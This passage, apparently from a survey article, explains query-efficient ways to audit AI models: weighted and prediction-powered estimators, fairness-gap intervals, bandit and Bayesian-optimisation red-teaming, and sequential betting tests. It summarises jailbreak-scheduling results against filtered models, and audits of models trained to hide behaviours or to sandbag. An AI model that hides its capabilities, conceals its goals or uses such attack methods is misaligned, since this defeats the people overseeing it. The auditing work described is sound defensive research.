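An auditor can also save on judging. Suppose the auditor can collect 10,000 answers about doses, but the pharmacist has time to check only 500. A language model judges all 10,000, and the pharmacist checks a random 500 of them. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two sets of verdicts:

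estimate = judge's failure rate on all the answers + average of (pharmacist's verdict − judge's verdict) on the checked answers

If the judge flags 22% of the answers and the pharmacist finds that it flags two percentage points too many, the estimate is 20%. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided the pharmacist is right. The judge's quality affects only the margin of error. If the true rate is 20% and the judge is wrong about 2% of answers, equally often in each direction, the standard error is 0.75 percentage points. With the pharmacist's 500 verdicts alone, the standard error would be 1.8 points, and the pharmacist would have to check nearly 2,900 answers to match the combined method without the judge.

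The method can make an estimate less precise when failures are rare. The judge in the earlier example wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. If only ten in 10,000 answers are dangerous, using that judge gives a standard error of 0.46 points, compared with 0.14 from the pharmacist's verdicts alone, because the false alarms add more noise than information. Later versions of the method let the auditor give a poor judge less weight.

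In active statistical inference, which Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2024, the pharmacist is more likely to check answers the judge is less certain about. The method then divides each correction by the probability that the pharmacist would check that answer, much like the weighting in active testing.

Neither method reduces the number of queries in this example, because the auditor still collects all 10,000 answers. To save queries, the auditor would need a surrogate that predicts failures from the questions alone. The surrogate would replace the judge in the formula, and the auditor would get the 500 verdicts by querying the model.

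### An upper and a lower value for a fairness gap

The largest reported savings come from fairness audits. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor, for models that give each text a score, such as a toxicity score for an online comment. The auditor wants to know whether the scores are as reliable for one group of people as for another. Hartmann and colleagues measure reliability by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The fairness gap is the difference in AUC between the two groups.

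After each batch of queries, BAFA trains two small surrogate models, one to make the gap as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. Both must match the audited model's scores to within 0.01 on every comment queried so far. The two resulting gaps form an interval, and the auditor reports its midpoint. The next 16 queries go to the comments on which the surrogates' scores differ most. If their scores for a comment differ by more than 0.02, at least one must be more than 0.01 away from the audited model's score, so querying that comment should shrink the interval.

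Hartmann and colleagues ran two audits, each on a pool of about 50,000 texts. The first tested a toxicity model on CivilComments, a collection of comments on news sites. They had corrupted the model's training labels to create a large gap of about 0.14. The second tested how reliably GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's occupations from the short biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset. They found a natural gap of between 0.02 and 0.045 between its reliability for men and for women.

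The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below a target. Stratified sampling draws cases at random while keeping each group's share the same as in the pool. The middle method uses BAFA's two surrogates to calculate the gap but chooses its queries by stratified sampling.

| Audit | Target error | Stratified sampling | Two surrogates, stratified queries | BAFA |
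|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| CivilComments | 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

BAFA needed 144 queries on CivilComments, 41 times fewer than stratified sampling, but most of that saving comes from its two surrogates rather than from choosing informative queries. The surrogates alone reduce the number of queries 13-fold, and choosing queries actively reduces it about threefold more. With GPT-4.1-mini, the corresponding factors are 3.4 and 1.5. An auditor who can estimate the gap well from random queries would already get most of the benefit.

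The savings are much smaller at the looser target. For GPT-4.1-mini, that target is also too easy to be of much use. The true gap was at most 0.045, so an auditor who sent no queries and reported a gap of zero would have been within 0.05. After 100 queries in this audit, BAFA's average error was 0.098, compared with 0.058 for stratified sampling, and BAFA became the more accurate method only later.

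A real auditor could not have known to stop at 144 or 340 queries. Hartmann and colleagues calculated the errors from the true gap, which they knew because they had scores for the whole pool, and averaged them over 20 runs. An auditor has one run and does not know the true gap. The method includes a rule for stopping once the interval is narrow enough, but the experiments did not use it.

The interval contained the true gap 95% of the time in the first audit, where it would be a good guide, but only 33% of the time with GPT-4.1-mini. The misses were mostly small, with the true gap about 0.01 outside the interval on average, but that is a lot when the gap itself may be only 0.02. Hartmann and colleagues advise auditors to treat the interval as a rough indicator when the surrogate and the audited model have different architectures. An auditor who checks the interval after every batch would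 also need anytime validity, a guarantee that holds no matter how often they check, which BAFA's interval doesn't have.

The logic behind the interval explains these results. The true gap must lie between the two extremes if some surrogate of the chosen type can imitate the audited model closely and training finds the extremes. BAFA's surrogates are versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. They could imitate the planted toxicity model, which is also a version of BERT, much better than they could imitate GPT-4.1-mini.

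BAFA also needs several hours of GPU time for each audit. At Hugging Face's listed prices for short text queries, the 1,408 queries BAFA saved on Bias in Bios would cost between 35 cents and $63. The method therefore makes most sense for auditors who face tight rate limits or unusually expensive queries.

### How few queries could be enough?

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, prove a limit on every active auditor that compares *k* groups by sending the model one person's details from each group and learning how its decisions differ. The auditor must learn a comparison function, which predicts these differences for any such set of people. With probability at least 1 − δ, the function must be wrong on at most a fraction ε of sets.

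The number of queries needed in the worst case is at least some constant times the larger of these two quantities:

[(1 − 2δ)/(1 − δ)] × min(*s*, 1/(2ε)) and [1 − 2ε − 2δ(1 − ε)] × *D*

Both *s* and *D* describe how varied the possible comparison functions are. The first, *s*, is the largest number of sets of people for which some possible function has, for each set, an alternative that differs from it only on that set. The auditor has to query every set to rule out all the alternatives, because an answer about one set gives no information about the others. The second, *D*, is the Daniely–Shwartz dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns of answers a class of functions can produce.

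The first quantity cannot exceed 25 when ε = 0.02, so it is a weak limit at the accuracy most auditors want. The second has no such maximum and can be very large for a very flexible class of models. This agrees with what Godinot and colleagues found earlier, that choosing questions cleverly does not help when a company's model can produce any pattern of answers.

Ajarra and Basu also give a method whose query count comes close to the limit in some cases. For small ε, it needs roughly *s* queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Estimating each group's rate directly from random queries takes on the order of *k*/ε² queries, however complicated the model is. Active selection can therefore save many queries if the auditor knows that the model belongs to a simple class, but outside auditors of large language models rarely know this.

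The limit does not apply to auditors who only want to know the size of the gap between two groups. A comparison function that is wrong on at most 2% of sets gives the gap to within 0.04, but an auditor can also estimate the gap well without learning the function. Learning the function takes extra queries, but it also shows where the model treats the groups differently, which a developer would need to know to fix it.

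### Failures missing from the surrogate's training

The weighted estimator has the strongest guarantee of these methods. Its estimates are right on average for any surrogate, as long as every case has some chance of selection and the judge is correct. But that guarantee applies only to the pool, and it gives little assurance about the result of a single audit when failures are rare.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 dose questions includes 20 about elderly kidney patients, and the model gets only those 20 wrong, for a failure rate of 0.2%. The surrogate has no examples of this mistake, so it gives these questions a tenth of the selection probability they would have in a random sample. With 300 queries, the auditor will miss all 20 about 94% of the time and report a failure rate of zero. A random sample of the same size would miss them all 55% of the time. In most of the remaining audits, the auditor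 finds one failure, gives it a weight of about ten, and reports a rate of about 3.3%. The reported rates average 0.2% over many audits, but any single audit is unlikely to report a rate close to that.

The usual error estimates can be far too low when an audit finds no failures. Berrada and colleagues estimate the error of a single audit by resampling its weighted losses many times and measuring how much the average varies. They say that this has no theoretical guarantee, though it worked well in most of their experiments. If an audit finds no failures, all the weighted losses are zero, so the average never varies and the estimated error is zero. Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues (2021) noticed the same problem in a related method in *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation*. When a sample happened to contain none of the rare cases, the error estimate could be far too low. They add a tiny constant to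 keep the estimate from reaching exactly zero, but this does not measure how large the error is.

Yilmaz and colleagues also found that a classifier's own probabilities were too confident to use safely for choosing cases. They average each probability with 50%, giving the classifier's figure 90% of the weight. If the classifier's estimated chance of a mistake is 0.1%, the weighted average is 5.1%, so the auditor still checks some cases that look safe.

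A minimum chance of selection also lets the auditor calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If every case keeps at least a tenth of the chance it would have in a random sample, 300 queries without a failure give an upper bound of about 10% at 95% confidence, compared with 1% for a purely random sample of the same size. If the auditor chooses half of the queries at random and half with the surrogate, the bound is about 2%. This audit would still probably miss the kidney patients, and the surrogate cannot learn to predict failures on their cases until someone has found a few.

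## The case for searching where failures seem likely

Auditors who favour searching mainly aim to find failures, such as wrong doses for kidney patients. They try a broad set of requests, then send the next queries wherever they see the strongest signs of weakness, without trying to keep the sample representative.

*CALM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats auditing a black-box model as an optimisation problem in which the auditor searches for inputs that produce illegal, immoral or unsafe answers. The search is hard because such inputs are scarce among an enormous number of possible prompts.

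Searching where failures seem likely suits harms where a single case would change what people do. A developer who sees the assistant recommend a fatal dose for an infant can repair the fault, and a regulator can delay the release. Neither needs to know whether the failure rate is 0.2% or 0.3%.

### Making sure the failure is real

One failure can be evidence this strong only if it is genuine. By Kaur's formula, if a testing procedure wrongly reports a dangerous capability in 5% of the models that lack it, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that a model has the capability by up to 20. If the false-positive rate is 50%, the finding at most doubles the odds.

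Automatic scorers can have very high false-positive rates. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI tools for security testing, describes a test run that reported many successful attacks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that scorers that look for telltale phrases catch about 90% of real failures but also flag about 30% of harmless answers. If 1% of attempts really succeed, the share of flagged answers that are real failures is

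(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) = 2.9%

An auditor who finds an apparent failure should repeat the request in a fresh conversation and have a different judge score the new answer, because the original judge would probably repeat any mistake. False alarms distort the failure count in both random samples and searches, but they do more damage in a search because they also lead the auditor to send more queries to a category where nothing is wrong.

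### Thompson sampling on two categories

The auditor has to decide how long to pursue a weakness before looking elsewhere. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. In an audit, each machine is a category of requests, and a payout is a failure.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is one of the most common solutions. Suppose the auditor of the medicines assistant has sent ten queries about elderly patients and found no failures, and ten about infants and found one. The auditor begins with a uniform prior for each category, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *f* failures and *s* safe answers, the updated distribution is Beta(*f* + 1, *s* + 1). That gives Beta(1, 11) for elderly patients, with an average failure rate of 8.3%, and Beta(2, 10) for infants,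 with an average of 16.7%.

A computer now draws one random failure rate from each distribution, and the auditor sends the next query to the category with the higher draw. The probability that this is the infant category is

1 − (10 × 11)/(21 × 22) = 76%

The auditor then updates the distribution for the chosen category and draws again. The probability of choosing infants rises to 88% if the next infant query produces another failure, and falls to 74% if it produces a safe answer. After sixteen more safe answers about infants, with no further queries about the elderly, the two categories would be about equally likely to be chosen next.

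Under this rule, the auditor still sends some queries to categories that look safe, and sends more when there is little evidence. A category with no queries yet has an expected failure rate of 50% under the uniform prior, so the auditor will usually try it early.

### Upper confidence bounds and greedy rules

An upper-confidence-bound rule involves no random draws. It gives each category a score made up of its observed failure rate and a bonus for uncertainty, and the auditor always picks the highest score. In a standard version, the score after *n* queries in the category and *t* queries overall is

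*f*/*n* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

With ten queries in each category, the bonus is 0.77, so the elderly category scores 0.77 and the infant category 0.87. The auditor asks about infants next. After only three more safe answers about infants, the elderly category has the higher score and gets the next query.

This rule explores much more than Thompson sampling does. The bonus of 77 percentage points is far larger than the 10-point difference in observed failure rates, so an auditor with a small budget would divide it almost evenly across categories. The rule also gives every untried category an infinite score. *Baikal* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search large collections of data, points out that if the budget is about as large as the number of options, the rule tries each option once in arbitrary order, which is the same as choosing at random.

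The ε-greedy rule is simpler. With probability 1 − ε, the auditor picks the category with the highest failure rate so far, and otherwise picks one at random. In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) used both this rule and the upper-confidence-bound rule to choose among ten styles of adversarial prompt. With one attempt per request, the ε-greedy rule did better on five of the six models tested. With ten attempts, the upper-confidence-bound rule did better on three and tied on two. On GPT-4o, for example, the ε-greedy rule had a success rate of 37% with one attempt and 86% with ten, compared with 30% and 93% for the upper-confidence-bound rule. These rates may be too high, because Ziakas and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

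### Bayesian optimisation over prompts

Bandit rules treat categories as unrelated, so a failure on infant doses does not make a query about toddler doses more likely. Bayesian optimisation uses the similarity between individual prompts to choose the next query.

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of Bayesian optimization to red teaming language models. The method starts with a large pool of prompts and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. After a few random queries, it fits a Gaussian process, a surrogate model that predicts how offensive the answer to every other prompt will be and how uncertain each prediction is. Similar prompts get similar predictions.

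The method then looks for the prompt with the highest expected improvement. If *f*(*x*) is the unknown score for prompt *x* and *f*<sup>+</sup> is a reference score, the expected improvement is the average of max(*f*(*x*) − *f*<sup>+</sup>, 0) over the predicted distribution of *f*(*x*). Suppose scores above 0 count as failures and the reference score is 0. A prompt with a predicted score of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.008. For a second prompt, with a predicted score of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected improvement is 0.084, ten times as much. The auditor should try the second prompt first, even though its predicted score is lower, because that prediction is much less certain.

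Lee and colleagues adapted Bayesian optimisation for auditing in two ways. The standard method looks for a result better than the best so far, so after one very offensive answer it would stop looking for milder failures. They cap the score to beat at the failure threshold, so every further failure still counts. They also subtract a penalty for prompts that resemble ones that already caused failures, since an auditor learns little from fifty versions of the same failure.

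Within 20,000 queries, a version of the method that also replaces words in the prompts found more than three times as many failures in BlenderBot-3B, an old and weak chatbot, as earlier methods did.

*Where World Models Break* (2026) tests a much smaller budget on a different kind of AI system, which predicts how an environment will change. With 64 queries and 12,016 candidate inputs, random search found an error above a chosen threshold in 10.9% of runs, while a Gaussian process with an upper-confidence-bound rule found one in 40.6%. The worst errors found differed less, with average scores of 1.512 for random search and 1.547 for the Gaussian process, against a threshold of 1.60. When the threshold is near the top of the range, a small improvement in the search can produce a large difference in success rates.

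### Fifty trials out of 824

A good allocation rule helps most in audits of agents, because each trial is expensive. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested several rules on 70 airline customer-service tasks. It scored each task's impact from 1, for looking something up, to 5, for an action the agent cannot undo. The paper's main rule draws a failure rate for each task by Thompson sampling, multiplies it by the impact score, and picks the task with the highest result. A simple statistical model predicts failure rates for untried tasks from features such as whether the task involves a payment.

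The table shows the impact-weighted total found with each rule, as a percentage of what someone who knew every outcome in advance could have found with the same number of trials.

| Rule | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers for each task | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far (greedy) | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest failure rate × impact (greedy) | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
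| Thompson sampling with impact and task features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

Thompson sampling's lead over equal allocation shrinks from 61 percentage points at 50 trials to 19 at 700. Some of this shrinkage is inevitable, since there were only 824 trials in total and any rule that uses nearly all of them will find nearly all the failures. At 50 trials, most of the lead comes from knowing the impact scores and returning to tasks that have failed. The greedy rule does both and is only four points behind Thompson sampling.

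Maji and Ghose Chowdhury compared the rules using 824 attempts they had already recorded from a GPT-4o agent, with 6 to 17 attempts at each of 70 tasks. For each rule, they shuffled each task's recorded outcomes and revealed one whenever the rule picked that task. They repeated this 30 times. The comparison is fair if the order of trials does not affect the outcomes, but it does not show whether a rule could lead an auditor to failures outside those tasks.

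The failures were also common. The paper's cost figures imply that equal allocation found about 22 failures in 50 trials and Thompson sampling about 44. Since the number of failures only doubled, the rest of the improvement came from choosing tasks with higher impact scores. Repeated failures on the same task counted in full, although a tenth repetition does little to help an auditor demonstrate a problem. If the failure rate had been one in 1,000 on every task, 50 trials would have produced no failures 95% of the time, leaving a bandit rule with no failures to guide its choice of tasks.

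### When last year's weaknesses are out of date

An auditor who has tested similar models before can start with the methods that worked then. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares this rule with others, using a fixed library of 30 known attack methods and allowing five attempts per harmful request. One rule ranked the methods by past success. Another gave that ranking to a language model, along with descriptions of the methods and the target, and asked it to order the methods for each request. Two more rules updated the order using the results of earlier requests, one by Thompson sampling and the other by adjusting the language model's ranking.

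The table shows the percentage of requests on which GPT-5.2 failed within five attempts. The middle column shows results with LlamaGuard, a separate model that screens for unsafe content. The last column shows results without the record of past success, so the first rule uses a random order.

| Rule | No added filter | With LlamaGuard | No filter, no past record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past success | 77.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
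| Past success and language model | 79.0% | 28.0% | 55.0% |
| Past success and Thompson sampling | 77.6% | 25.4% | 64.0% |
| Past success, language model and feedback | 79.8% | 34.6% | 61.0% |

Without the filter, the old ranking worked almost as well as anything else. On an easier target, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the old ranking had a higher first-attempt success rate than Thompson sampling (92% versus 86%), because Thompson sampling's random draws sometimes put a weaker method first.

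With the filter, the method previously ranked first fell out of the top ten, and the one previously ranked seventh became the best. An auditor who kept the old order would have found failures on 19% of requests, while a better order of the same methods would have found them on at least 35%. Most of the drop from 77% still came from the filter, which made the model harder to attack in any order.

Thompson sampling's advantage over the old ranking is uncertain here, because its result with the filter varied by 7 percentage points depending on the order of the requests, about as much as its lead. The rule that combined all three sources varied by only 1 point.

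### Two categories out of twelve

A search that follows weaknesses can leave other areas almost untested. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes the tests, a second answers them and a third judges the answers. The system uses Thompson sampling to choose among risk categories. In one run with twelve categories and 99 tests, the first twelve tests covered each category once and found no failures. Of the other 87, the first found a failure, and 58 went to just two categories.

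Under Thompson sampling, all twelve categories have the same chance of selection, about 8%, after one safe answer in each. If one category then produces a failure, its chance rises to about 19%, and each further failure there raises it again.

The other ten categories shared 29 tests. Counting the first round, each had about four on average. If all four answers in a category were safe, and the tests were independent random queries, the upper confidence bound on its failure rate would still be 53%. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury likewise warn that a task given few trials under their own rule should not be treated as safe.

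The failure rate in a search also depends heavily on the choice of test writer and judge. Zhang and colleagues tested one model, Kimi K2.6, with every combination of seven test writers and seven judges, and the share of tests that ended in failure ranged from 8% to 77%. Averaged over the judges, the rate was 13% when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote the tests and 58% when GPT-5.5 did. Zhang and colleagues therefore state that their rates do not estimate how often failures occur in real use. They give no confidence intervals, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

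### What a failed search shows

An expert who spends a week trying unsuccessfully to make a model fail has completed only one trial, however many queries the attempt used. For a second trial, Kaur requires a fresh start with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

The value of a failed campaign depends on two rates. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that the procedure succeeds on a model that has the dangerous behaviour, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the probability that it reports success on one that lacks it. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model has the behaviour by

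(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)

In Kaur's example, *q*<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and *q*<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, so the odds fall ninefold. An auditor who started at even odds would now put the probability at 10%. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds. An auditor would need about 4,400 random queries without a failure to get equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

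If both rates are 0.9, neither a failed campaign nor a successful one provides any evidence, because each outcome is equally likely with either kind of model. With rates of 0.9 and 0.85, five independent failed campaigns together give 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one campaign gives in the first example. A high success rate is therefore not enough to show that a search procedure is useful.

To measure *q*<sub>1</sub>, auditors need positive controls, which are models known to have the behaviour. Kaur writes that AI companies often build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about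 its hidden behaviour.

With ordinary chat access, the agent guessed correctly at least once in 35.5% of runs. With the best additional tool, which generates many varied prompts automatically, it did so in 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average across all tools was 22.2%. If the agent never raised a false alarm, a failed run would lower the probability of a hidden behaviour from 50% to 39% with ordinary chat access, or to 30% with the best tool.

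Repeating the run helps less than these averages suggest. Five independent failures at a success rate of 35.5% would cut the odds ninefold, as in Kaur's example. But the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one type of model. If a model had that bias, five runs would all miss it about 72% of the time. The auditor does not know which behaviour to expect, so five failures may only mean that the model has a behaviour this agent is bad at finding.

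All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark does not supply *q*<sub>0</sub>. To estimate it, auditors need negative controls, which are models known to lack the behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise with such controls, led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they hid a capability during a test. The team gave the other three odd but harmless habits to mislead the auditors. The auditing team had 160 person-hours and could study the models' answers and internal activity. It caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly identified all three harmless models as sandbagging.

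Without the harmless models, readers would have seen a detection rate of 50% and might have thought the methods promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models, five of them from a practice round, and one auditing team are too small a sample for any statistical guarantee. Controls may also be easier to catch than the model an auditor cares about, especially if that model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

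### Kinds of failure that nobody has found yet

After a successful search, auditors still don't know how much remains to be found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species, and they often use the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. The estimated probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

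Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 random dose questions and finds twelve failures. Six concern infants, three concern kidney patients, and the other three are each of a different kind. Three kinds of failure therefore appeared only once, so the estimated probability that the next query will reveal a new kind is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. The estimate depends on how the auditor sorts the failures, and would be 1.2% if all twelve counted as different kinds.

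The appendix to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error guarantee for *N* independent draws from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

1/*N* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/*N*)

of the truth. For 1,000 queries at 95% confidence, that is 16 percentage points, so the guarantee is nearly useless for an estimate of 0.3%. The ordinary upper confidence bound on all failures together, known and unknown, is about 1.9% for the same data. The Good–Turing estimate may be much closer to the truth than its guarantee promises, but an auditor could not certify anything with it.

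*STADS* (2018) applies the same idea to fuzzing, a way of testing software by sending it automatically generated inputs to find bugs. The paper treats the probability of a new discovery as a measure of the remaining risk.

The Good–Turing estimate assumes independent draws from one distribution, and adaptive search violates that assumption. When a bandit rule finds a failure on infant doses, it sends more infant questions, and kinds of failure that had appeared once soon appear several times. The estimate then falls because the search has narrowed, even if many other kinds remain. Lee and colleagues' diversity penalty has the opposite effect, since it steers the search away from repeats and keeps the number of single appearances high. In *STADS*, the bias from adaptive search was largest at the beginning of a campaign and declined as discoveries slowed, so an auditor with a few hundred queries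 may run out while the bias is still large.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests borrowing a correction from ecology, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which gives each observation more weight the less likely it was to enter the sample. Like the similar weighting in active testing, it requires every case to have some chance of selection. An auditor who uses Thompson sampling can calculate those chances, such as the 76% for infant questions. An upper-confidence-bound rule always picks the category with the highest score, so the others have no chance of selection at that step and the correction can't be applied. Some statistical tests remain valid under adaptive search, but they apply to the failure rate rather than to undiscovered kinds of failure. To make estimates about undiscovered kinds, the auditor can set aside part of the budget for random queries and, using only those queries,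 count the kinds of failure that appear once.

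## The case for testing until the evidence is sufficient

An auditor who uses earlier answers to choose each query usually wants to use them to decide when to stop, too. If the model gets three of the first four questions wrong, sending the remaining 296 of a planned 300 seems wasteful. If the results are borderline after 300, the auditor would like to send more. With ordinary fixed-sample tests, the auditor can't validly stop early or add queries in response to the results.

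Sequential tests do, because their guarantees are anytime-valid: they hold however often the auditor checks.

### How repeated looks produce false alarms

A *p*-value is the probability of results at least as bad as the ones observed if the hypothesis under test is true. By convention, a value below 5% counts as evidence against the hypothesis. An auditor who calculates it once, after a planned number of queries, will reject a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

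Suppose an auditor tests the claim that a model fails on at most 1% of requests, and the true rate is exactly 1%. If the auditor checks the result once, after 300 queries, the chance of a false accusation is about 3%. If the auditor checks after every answer and stops as soon as the *p*-value drops below 5%, the chance within 300 queries rises to about 16%. One failure in the first five queries is enough to stop the test and produce a false accusation, as are two in the first 35 or three in the first 82. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking forever is certain to reject a true hypothesis.

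Medical researchers met this problem decades ago, when they began checking clinical trial results before the trials had finished. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe the two-page note in which McPherson explained it to doctors. McPherson showed that ten looks at the data raise a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, and that a stricter threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. This correction requires planning the number and timing of the looks in advance, which an auditor following up leads may be unable to do.

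### Wald's sequential test

In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) had already published a test that works however many times the tester looks at the data. It was first used to check the quality of manufactured goods.

The tester chooses two failure rates, such as a limit of 1% and an alternative of 0.2%. The tester starts a score at 1 and, after each answer, multiplies the score by the answer's probability at the alternative rate divided by its probability at the limit. A safe answer multiplies the score by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and a failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. Once the score reaches 20, the tester can certify that the failure rate is below 1%. If the model fails 1% of the time or more, the score has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the test continues. Wald's full test also has a lower boundary, where the tester stops and accepts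 the 1% rate.

The choice of alternative determines how much a failure costs:

| Alternative rate | Safe answers in a row to certify a rate below 1% | Extra safe answers needed after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 299 | Certification becomes impossible |
| 0.1% | 332 | about 254 |
| 0.2% | 373 | about 200 |
| 0.5% | 595 | about 138 |

The top row matches the fixed sample with no failures allowed, which the medicines assistant (true failure rate 0.2%) passed only 55% of the time. With the 0.2% alternative and no cap on queries, the auditor would always eventually certify the assistant, after about 620 queries on average. An auditor limited to 300 queries could not certify any model using this alternative, because certification takes at least 373 queries even with no failures.

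### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

Later statisticians generalised Wald's score into the e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of the e-process is at most 1, no matter when the auditor stops.

*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) explains sequential testing as a betting game. The auditor starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis before each answer. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so no betting strategy makes money on average. A large gain is therefore evidence that the hypothesis is false.

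Ville's inequality gives the wealth an auditor must reach to reject the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true and the auditor starts with $1, the probability that the auditor's wealth ever reaches $1/α is at most α. For α = 5%, the threshold is $20. If the probability of reaching $20 were higher than 5%, a bettor could stop on reaching it and would have more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

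Suppose the auditor tests the hypothesis that a model's accuracy is at least 0.9 and bets that it is 0.6. A failure has a probability of 0.4 under the bet and 0.1 under the hypothesis, so it multiplies the auditor's wealth by 4. A pass multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. At an accuracy of exactly 0.9, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair. At any higher accuracy, the auditor loses money on average.

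| Query | Answer | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | 4 | $4.00 |
| 2 | Pass | 2/3 | $2.67 |
| 3 | Fail | 4 | $10.67 |
| 4 | Fail | 4 | $42.67 |

The wealth passes $20 at the fourth query, and the auditor can stop there and reject the hypothesis. If the query budget had run out after the third query, a second auditor could have continued later from $10.67. With *p*-values, such an unplanned extension would break the guarantee. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that e-processes don't require committing to a sample size.

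The auditor may use everything learned so far to choose the next question, for example by following a bandit rule, but has to place each bet before seeing the answer and count every answer. The guarantee doesn't hold if the auditor runs twenty separate audits, each starting with $1, and publishes only the one that ends with the most money.

### Betting on twelve categories at once

An auditor may want to know whether a model has a problem in any of twelve categories of request. Bharti and colleagues study this case with a separate $1 bet in each category. In the standard approach, the auditor looks only at the largest fortune and raises the threshold from $20 to $20 × 12 = $240 to allow for twelve chances of a lucky run.

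The auditor can also average the twelve fortunes and keep the threshold at $20. The average is never less than a twelfth of the largest fortune, so this test never stops later than the standard one. If the categories are independent, multiplying the fortunes is also valid, and it works much better when the problem is widespread. Twelve fortunes of $1.30 average $1.30, but their product is $23.30. When only one category is weak, the fortunes from the sound categories reduce the product. With one fortune of $240 and eleven of $0.70, the average is $20.64 and the product is $4.75.

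Bharti and colleagues combine the two in a balanced test. If few categories are weak, the number of rounds it needs grows at most logarithmically with the number of categories, as in the standard test. If many are weak, it needs fewer rounds as the number of categories grows. Each round takes one query per category, so an auditor who pays by the query saves less than the number of rounds suggests.

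### The model's hypothesis and the auditor's hypothesis

Each of these tests requires a hypothesis. An adaptive search cannot be used to test a hypothesis about average performance, so Zhou and colleagues propose testing two opposing claims at once.

The auditor tests the hypothesis that every subgroup making up at least a share ε of inputs has an average score of at least *q*. A subgroup that large with a lower average score is a failure mode. If the auditor's bets against this hypothesis grow to $20, the auditor reports that a failure mode exists.

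The auditor hypothesizes that their search strategy will find a failure mode, meaning that from query *m* onward it will select only subgroups that score below *q*. If the evidence against this hypothesis reaches $20, the model passes the audit.

The auditor can run both tests with a threshold of $20 and still have at most a 5% chance of a false conclusion. Two tests would normally need a stricter threshold, but these two hypotheses cannot both be true. A strategy cannot settle on a failure mode if none exists.

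### Four ways to bet against the model

Zhou and colleagues compare four e-processes for testing the model's hypothesis. The e-processes differ in how the auditor chooses the accuracy to bet on and in when the betting starts.

| E-process | Accuracy the auditor bets on | Start of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| LR (likelihood ratio) | A fixed value below *q* | First query |
| LR-UI (with universal inference) | An estimate from earlier answers | First query |
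| SR-LR (with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure) | A fixed value below *q* | Stake divided among many possible starts |
| SR-LR-UI | An estimate from earlier answers | Stake divided among many possible starts |

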